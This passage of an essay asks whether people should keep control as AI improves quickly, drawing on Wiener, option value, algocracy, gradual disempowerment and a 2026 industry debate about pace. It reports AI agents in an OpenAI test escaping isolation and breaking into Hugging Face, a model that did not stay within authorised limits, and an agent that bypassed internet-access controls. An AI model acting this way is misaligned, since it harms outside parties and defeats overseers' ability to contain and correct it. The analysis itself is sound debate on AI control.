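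The ants' lack of instincts is also less alarming for a successor that can read. A superintelligent AI could study how societies and species fail, and unlike the pigeon-brained ants, it could write itself instructions. It might also keep people around to help if it got stuck. That would work only if it recognised that it was stuck and wanted to change, and a fault in its values could prevent both. The story therefore gives a practical reason to let the old and new ants live side by side for many generations before anyone gets rid of the old ones, though it doesn't show that artificial successors would fail.

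## Deciding who keeps control while machines improve faster

The last step of the argument from speed is that people should not hold the machines back. Someone could accept this step and still reject replacing people with machines, because people might go on living, perhaps very comfortably, while faster-improving machines ran their governments, companies and armies. Whether people should agree to that depends on what they would be giving up.

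### What control is

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that people who warn about losing control of AI rarely explain what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Under this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because the sun comes up whatever we do, and a lottery winner doesn't control the draw, because she can't win reliably.

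On this definition, people can be in control without steering every machine themselves. A taxi passenger controls her journey without touching the wheel. She can choose a destination and change her mind, she can see where the car is going and speak up in time if it takes a wrong turn, she has enough money for a detour, and the driver's aims fit hers. Chin and colleagues apply the same four conditions to companies, countries and humanity as a whole.

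Requiring a person to approve a decision doesn't guarantee any of this. In May 2026 Starbucks Korea launched a "Tank Day" tumbler promotion on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre. Many Koreans took its slogan as mockery of their democracy movement, and the company ended up firing its chief executive. According to the company's investigation, an AI tool had produced the slogan. Seven people reportedly took part in a four-stage approval process, but some signed off without opening the attachments, and someone added the slogan later without submitting it for approval.

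Control also belongs to particular people or institutions. A government that uses AI to watch its citizens gains control at their expense. "People should keep control" can therefore mean that every adult should have a say, that elected governments should, or merely that the machines' owners should be human. The reasons for keeping control don't all support the same version of the claim.

### Time to correct mistakes

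The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argues against the popular belief that a machine can do only what its makers put into it, and that people can therefore always correct it. His counterexample is a checkers program that learned from past games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could beat the person who had programmed it.

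Wiener thinks people may eventually be able to understand any machine, but if it works much faster than they do, they may not understand what it did until it has finished. An off switch doesn't solve this, since "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He compares our position to locomotor ataxia, an illness in which the muscles work but the patient can no longer sense where his limbs are and falls over.

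His everyday example is a bottle factory that runs at maximum output until unsaleable stock bankrupts the owner, who learns too late that he should have stopped six months earlier. At 1,000 bottles a day, six months of unwanted production is about 180,000 bottles. If the factory ran ten times as fast, the owner would have to notice the problem within 18 days to keep the loss the same.

Something similar happened in July 2026, when AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR's investigation the same month found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part. OpenAI moved to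 contain the agents after its discovery, a week after the attack had ended.

Machines that *improve* fast bring a danger beyond those of machines that *work* fast, because evidence about them goes out of date. Suppose a system's measured ability doubles every 120 days, which is close to some recent estimates for AI. Ninety days after a test, its ability is 2^(90/120), or about 1.7 times what it was, and after a year it is about 8 times. A bank that has seen a new clerk handle £1,000 loans honestly has some evidence about how he would handle £1,700 loans, but much less about £8,000 ones. If users never want to rely on a test of a version more than 10% less able than the current one, they have to repeat the test about every 18 days.

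When machines improve quickly, the fact that we could trust the last model is weaker evidence that we can trust the new one. But a machine with twice the ability isn't necessarily half as trustworthy, and some improvements make machines more reliable. Test results also still apply to a released model as long as it doesn't change.

Defenders of fast machines can argue that people already rely on devices too fast for them to supervise. Anti-lock brakes release and grip several times a second, and a car would be more dangerous if the driver had to approve each cycle. Wiener would partly agree, but he concluded that if we can't intervene once a machine has started, we had better be quite sure beforehand that its purpose is the one we really want. Engineers can be sure about brakes because they know exactly what brakes are for and can test them on an empty track. Nobody can yet specify what an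 economy is for, and there is no separate economy to run tests on.

Faster automatic monitors could watch the fast machines and may help a great deal. But people would need to know they could trust the monitors.

Slowness is a weakness when people need to stop something, but it can be useful when they are deciding what they want. Chin and colleagues observe that humanity has usually changed its goals gradually, so people had time to see the results. In third-century Rome, they say, Christians nursed plague victims while pagans left theirs for dead, and the new religion flourished once others saw that more people survived. International treaties are also slow, which may be an advantage when AI influences humanity's goals. If machines could change a society's aims every week, people would not have time to learn whether each change was good.

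### Keeping the option to change course

A handover gives a machine authority that people cannot later take back. Economists have studied such decisions since the 1970s, usually with forests as the example. A government that preserves an ancient forest this year can still clear it for farming next year, but it can't undo the clearing. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that keeping the choice open has a value that ordinary cost-benefit comparisons leave out. Economists call this option value, or quasi-option value.

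Suppose a machine has a 0.9 probability of turning out well, which would make a handover worth +100, and a 0.1 probability of turning out badly, which would make the handover worth −500. People could instead wait a year, losing 10 in value, and find out which kind of machine they have.

| Choice | If the machine is good | If the machine is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never hand over | 0 | 0 | 0 |
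| Hand over now | 100 | −500 | 40 |
| Wait, then decide | 90 | −10 | 80 |

An official who compared only "now" and "never" would choose to hand over now, since 40 is more than 0. Waiting is twice as good, because it lets people refuse the bad machine. If V is the value of the handover, then the option value is

average of max(V, 0) − max(average of V, 0)

The first term applies when people choose after learning the truth, and the second when they choose before. The difference here is 90 − 40 = 50, and subtracting what people lose by waiting leaves a gain of 40. The difference can never be negative, because knowing more before choosing can't make the best choice worse on average. Fisher (1997) points out in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that it also doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. Even someone who cares only about averages should wait here.

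Waiting stops paying if any of the numbers changes enough:

| What changes | Hand over now | Wait, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting costs 60 instead of 10 | 40 | 30 |
| The chance of a bad machine is 1% | 94 | 89 |
| People can undo a bad handover after losing 50 | 85 | 80 |
| The year teaches people nothing | 40 | 30 |

The last row is the most important for AI. Fisher stresses that postponing a decision has value only because the person who waits learns something. Suppose each year of testing exposes only half of the bad machines, and another year of testing is worthwhile as long as the chance that the machine is bad is above 4%. That chance starts at 10%, falls to 5.3% if the machine passes the first year's tests, and falls to 2.7% if it also passes the second year's. So people should wait two years and then hand over control if the machine has passed both years' tests.

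Fast improvement disrupts this calculation because the machine that passed the tests is obsolete by the end of the two years, and its successor may again have a 10% chance of being bad. People could avoid this by giving authority to the version they tested and keeping that version unchanged, but then they would lose the rapid improvement that was supposed to be the reason for choosing it.

Waiting can also do irreversible harm. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of global warming. If governments postpone action until the science improves, they avoid spending money they can't get back, but the planet warms in the meantime. Deaths from diseases that a superintelligence would have cured are also irreversible. The model can include these deaths among the harms of waiting, and if there are enough of them, waiting is no longer the best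 choice.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a more basic objection in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008). He notes that because time runs only one way, any loss is in a sense irreversible. This is true even of a wasted day, so irreversibility alone is a poor reason for caution. We also have to ask how much people would lose and whether anything could replace it. A handover of control would be a serious loss on both counts, because people would lose the power to correct their other mistakes.

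Option value can still be small in practice. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than getting the ordinary values of forest and farmland right. A handover decision, too, depends most on whether the −500 and the 10% are even roughly right, and nobody knows whether they are.

People can often delegate a job to a machine and still keep control of it. The payments company Klarna said its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer-service agents and held 2.3 million conversations in its first month. Service then got worse, especially in unusual cases, and the chief executive admitted that the cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire staff. Chin and colleagues, who describe this case, recommend giving AI more responsibility in small steps and reducing that responsibility when the AI does worse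 than whatever it replaced.

An organization can take work back from machines only while people can still do the job. Klarna could return to human customer service because it could hire people who knew how to do it. If a hospital lets machines read every scan for thirty years, the last radiologists retire, and a decision that was easy to reverse in the first year becomes a transfer of control that nobody voted for.

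### Consent and rule by algorithm

Even a machine that never made a serious mistake might lack the right to govern. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the philosopher John Danaher worries about systems in which computer algorithms collect and organise the information behind public decisions, and so limit what the people in those systems can do. He calls this "algocracy", and it already exists in part. It can develop without anything seizing power. For example, a tax office might let an algorithm choose whom to audit.

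Danaher distinguishes the complaint that such systems use people's data in secret, which is about privacy, from the complaint that people may be unable to understand the reasons for a decision even when nobody is hiding anything. He thinks the second is at least as serious. An official who has the power to overrule the algorithm can't use that power sensibly if he doesn't know why the algorithm picked a particular taxpayer.

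Danaher's argument borrows from the American philosopher David Estlund, who described a similar threat from experts. Suppose a way of making decisions is legitimate if it produces good results, and some people know better than others how to produce them. Then decisions should be more legitimate if those people have most or all of the authority. Estlund regards this conclusion as a danger to democracy, and Danaher points out that the experts could just as well be algorithms. The most respectable argument for basing authority on speed of improvement is that if knowing best gives someone the right to rule, whatever improves fastest will probably acquire that right sooner or later.

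We can block this argument by denying that only results matter. Danaher thinks legitimacy depends on both results and procedure. If it depended on results alone, a court could legitimately mistreat witnesses whenever that produced more accurate verdicts. Procedure isn't enough either, because people would then have to accept disastrous decisions as long as everyone had been treated politely.

Understanding how a decision was reached can also improve the results. Suppose human judges get 90 cases in 100 right, and appeals correct half of their mistakes, which brings the total to 95. A machine gets 94 right, but nobody can appeal because nobody can say what it got wrong. The human court then reaches more correct verdicts, even though the machine is more accurate than the judges are before appeals.

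If the machine got 99 cases in 100 right, though, it would have the better results, and the procedural argument would have to stand on its own. Danaher argues that resisting algocracy would mean giving up real benefits, and he doubts that we can find a satisfactory way to live with it.

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that opacity can make a government illegitimate but doesn't do so by itself. English juries support his view. They deliberate in secret and give no reasons, yet most people accept their verdicts, perhaps because jurors are fellow citizens picked at random for a single trial. If so, people who object to an opaque machine may be objecting to its permanent power and their own lack of any part in it.

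Some decisions lose much of their worth if people don't make them. If a machine could predict everyone's vote perfectly, a country could abolish elections and install the predicted winner. It would have the same president, but its citizens would no longer be governing themselves. Similarly, an apology that a machine composed and sent on its own initiative would hardly be an apology. But few people care who works out a railway timetable, so this reason supports human control over only some decisions. Human control can also do harm. If a patient dies because voters chose a worse health policy, the fact that people made the choice themselves does little to make up for the death.

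Consent doesn't fully settle the matter either. If 60% of a country voted for a handover, the other 40% would have to live under it, and so would everyone born later. Constitutions also bind people who never voted for them, but those people can amend them. A handover would take that power away from later generations and from everyone who voted against it.

### Losing control little by little

People might also lose control without deciding to give it up. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen even if AI improved only in small steps and no machine tried to seize power.

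They start from the observation that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present, and ask why. Part of the reason is that people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but these systems also depend on people. Wages have made up about 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumers do about 70% of the spending. A state that lives on its citizens' taxes has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing to work. If machines did the work and generated the tax revenue, the state would have much less reason to do so.

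Competition would drive the change. In a business with a 3% profit margin, a firm whose human checks add 5% to its costs will not last long once its rivals drop such checks. Kulveit and colleagues add that people who expect machines to take over a skill stop learning it, which makes the machines harder to do without. The owners of the machines could also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, so the institutions that might have protected people would be changing too.

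People could lose influence over the economy even as their incomes rise. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers earn 60. If output grows tenfold while their share falls to 12%, they earn 120, twice as much as before, but have far less influence over what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. If their share falls to 3%, they earn only 30 and have to compete with machines for land and energy. Disempowerment becomes absolute when people can no longer meet their basic needs.

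Norway is a partial counterexample. Its government has received enormous oil revenues since the 1970s and still treats its citizens well. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found the oil, and it still needs Norwegians to run the country. Several other oil states with weaker institutions have treated their people much worse. The comparison suggests that the danger is real but that good institutions can reduce it if people build them early enough.

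*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises a different objection, that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled, people would keep many of their jobs and the bargaining power that comes with them. The criticism is fair, but defenders of the argument from speed can't use it, because they rely on the same assumption.

### Whether leaders have to feel

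In *The human biological advantage over AI*, the Canadian writer William Stewart (2024) expects AI to evolve many times faster than living things and to outdo people at almost everything. He still thinks people should lead, because their central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord) lets them feel pain, fear and love.

In his view, we know that murder is wrong because we know what suffering is like, and reasoning alone could not teach this to something that had never suffered. A machine might behave kindly, but only as a strategy, which it could drop "in a single processing cycle". He compares such a machine to a psychopath who imitates sympathy to win people's trust.

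The argument needs several premises that Stewart asserts more than he proves. He says engineers can't build a nervous system because it has to grow, and can't simulate one because living cells depend on intricate three-dimensional shapes that digital systems represent badly. Yet computers already predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins very well. He also borrows the point, correctly, that a flight simulator doesn't fly, but a simulated pocket calculator does add, and nobody knows whether feeling is more like flying or adding.

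Stewart's own example shows that a nervous system isn't enough, since psychopaths and mice both have one. It also isn't obvious that a leader must have felt a harm to take it seriously. A good cancer surgeon need not have had cancer, and people born unable to feel physical pain can understand that it is wrong to hurt others. Stewart could fairly answer that these people know other kinds of suffering, but then the requirement is some experience of things going badly, and whether a machine could have that is still an open question.

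A more modest version of his argument is easier to defend. We generally want lawmakers to live under their own laws, because people take more care when they will share the consequences. An AI that felt nothing would have no stake in a famine, and we can't currently tell whether an AI feels anything. That is a reason not to put one in charge now, though better evidence could one day remove that reason.

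Stewart draws another conclusion that his premises don't support. He holds that even a conscious AI would not be the moral equal of a human, and that erasing one might be a great loss but not immoral. Most people would want a stronger reason than the lack of a spinal cord to accept this if the AI were conscious and wanted to go on existing.

### The case against keeping control

Richard Sutton thinks people overrate their claim to control the future. In his interview with Patel, he warns against feeling entitled to have things always go our way because "we are here first." He asks how much say one species on one planet ought to have. He also thinks humanity's record is not very good, and that most people have no real influence over nuclear weapons or even their own governments. He advises us to concentrate on our own lives and families, because anyone who insists on a particular future for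 the whole world will come into conflict with people who want a different one.

Much of this is sensible. An ordinary citizen has little power, and it would be foolish to plan the next thousand years in detail. But if most people have too little control, the obvious remedy is to share it more widely, and a handover would leave them with none. Sutton's advice also assumes that people will still be able to run their own lives, but a family can't pursue its local goals if a machine it can't influence decides where it may live.

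His worry about conflict also counts against a handover. People who give machines permanent authority impose their own idea of the future on everyone else, more thoroughly than any government has. Keeping the power to change course imposes less, because later generations can undo what was decided.

Patel suggests a middle way. Parents shouldn't plan for their son to become president, but they can teach him to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton asks whether there are any values that everybody shares, and Patel replies that parents educate their children without settling that question. The comparison with machines is useful but limited, because people have raised children for thousands of generations, children are very much like their parents, and parents don't give even a promising toddler control of the household.

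The harder objection to keeping people in control is their poor record. People have fought world wars and kept slaves, and a machine might well do better. If we knew that it would, the case for keeping control would have to rest on consent and the worth of governing ourselves. But we don't know that, and people have at least abolished slavery in law, which they could do because those who saw that it was wrong were able to change the rules.

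Keeping control also causes deaths if it delays medicine, as Bostrom's calculations show. The number of deaths depends on the kind of control. Requiring that people be able to withdraw a machine's authority need not slow the search for new drugs at all, but requiring a committee to approve every experiment might slow it badly.

Perhaps the most uncomfortable objection is that control could wrong the machines. Long, Sebo and Sims (2025), in *Is There a Tension between AI Safety and AI Welfare?*, point out that many safety measures would be seriously wrong if used on people. Developers confine AI systems, watch them constantly, deceive them in tests, alter their values and shut them down. If some AI systems have moral status, or soon will, protecting people is in moderately strong tension with treating the machines well. Long, Sebo and Sims recommend looking for measures that serve both aims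 and preparing for cases where none can be found.

Wiener had seen part of this in 1960. He thought slavery was wrong because it was cruel, and that it was also self-contradictory because owners wanted their slaves to be both intelligent and completely obedient. He says a clever Greek slave must often have ended up directing his Roman master. On this view, as a machine becomes more able, controlling it may become more wrong and is less likely to work.

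Moral status gives a being a claim to decent treatment, which is different from a claim to rule. Children have full moral status, but we don't let them vote or drive. We may also quarantine an innocent traveller who might carry a deadly disease, if we keep him comfortable and release him as soon as we can. Similar reasoning would apply to a conscious machine whose intentions nobody could check. But childhood and quarantine end, while people might find reasons to confine the machine forever. If we aren't willing to free such beings one day, it would be better not to make them.

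### The 2026 debate about pace

In September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies argued in public about whether to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI's improvement of itself "is starting to happen across the industry". He called for independent evaluators inside the companies, industry coordination on pace, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right" (*Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, September 2026).

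Like Butler's machine-breakers, Amodei treats speed as a reason for keeping control, but he wants to pace the machines, not smash them. Readers may reasonably ask whether a leading company also benefits when its rivals slow down. Anthropic's own history shows why he wants everyone to slow down together. In February 2026, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Kulveit and colleagues describe this same competitive pressure.

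Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, citing his own company's delay of a model (ETV Bharat, September 2026, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*). OpenAI also gave up the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits (Reuters, September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). These decisions are evidence that a company can restrain itself, but each company acted alone, and a few examples can't show that every company will stop when it should.

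Donald Trump said the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Axios (September 2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*. Taken literally, this is still a form of human control, but it gives that control to one person and protects people only as long as that person has good judgement. Trump also said he would not hold the technology back, according to the Associated Press (September 2026), in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*.

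People who oppose a slowdown often argue that a country that slows down will fall behind one that doesn't. This is a serious argument about which people will be in charge, but it gives no reason to put machines in charge. Racing may also be self-defeating. Chin and colleagues compare such races to the nuclear arms race, in which each side armed because the other might, and the danger grew for both. They also warn that companies with something to sell may exaggerate the threat.

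The Catholic Church approaches the question through human dignity. In May 2025, two days after his election, Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had responded to the first industrial revolution, and that AI was bringing another. His own contribution to the debate is titled *Magnifica Humanitas* ("magnificent humanity"). The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (January 2025) had already stated the main principle, that a person's worth doesn't depend on skills or achievements, and based it on the belief that God made human beings in his image. If the principle is right, no rate of improvement in machines could make people worth less. Those who don't share the belief need another basis for the principle, and many find one in the way we already treat newborn babies and the very old. The principle protects people from being discarded, but it doesn't settle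 which decisions they should keep for themselves.

Since then, events have moved towards both restraint and speed. By 25 September, OpenAI had paused the training of its most capable models after an agent in a training run bypassed the controls on its internet access (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026). The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.
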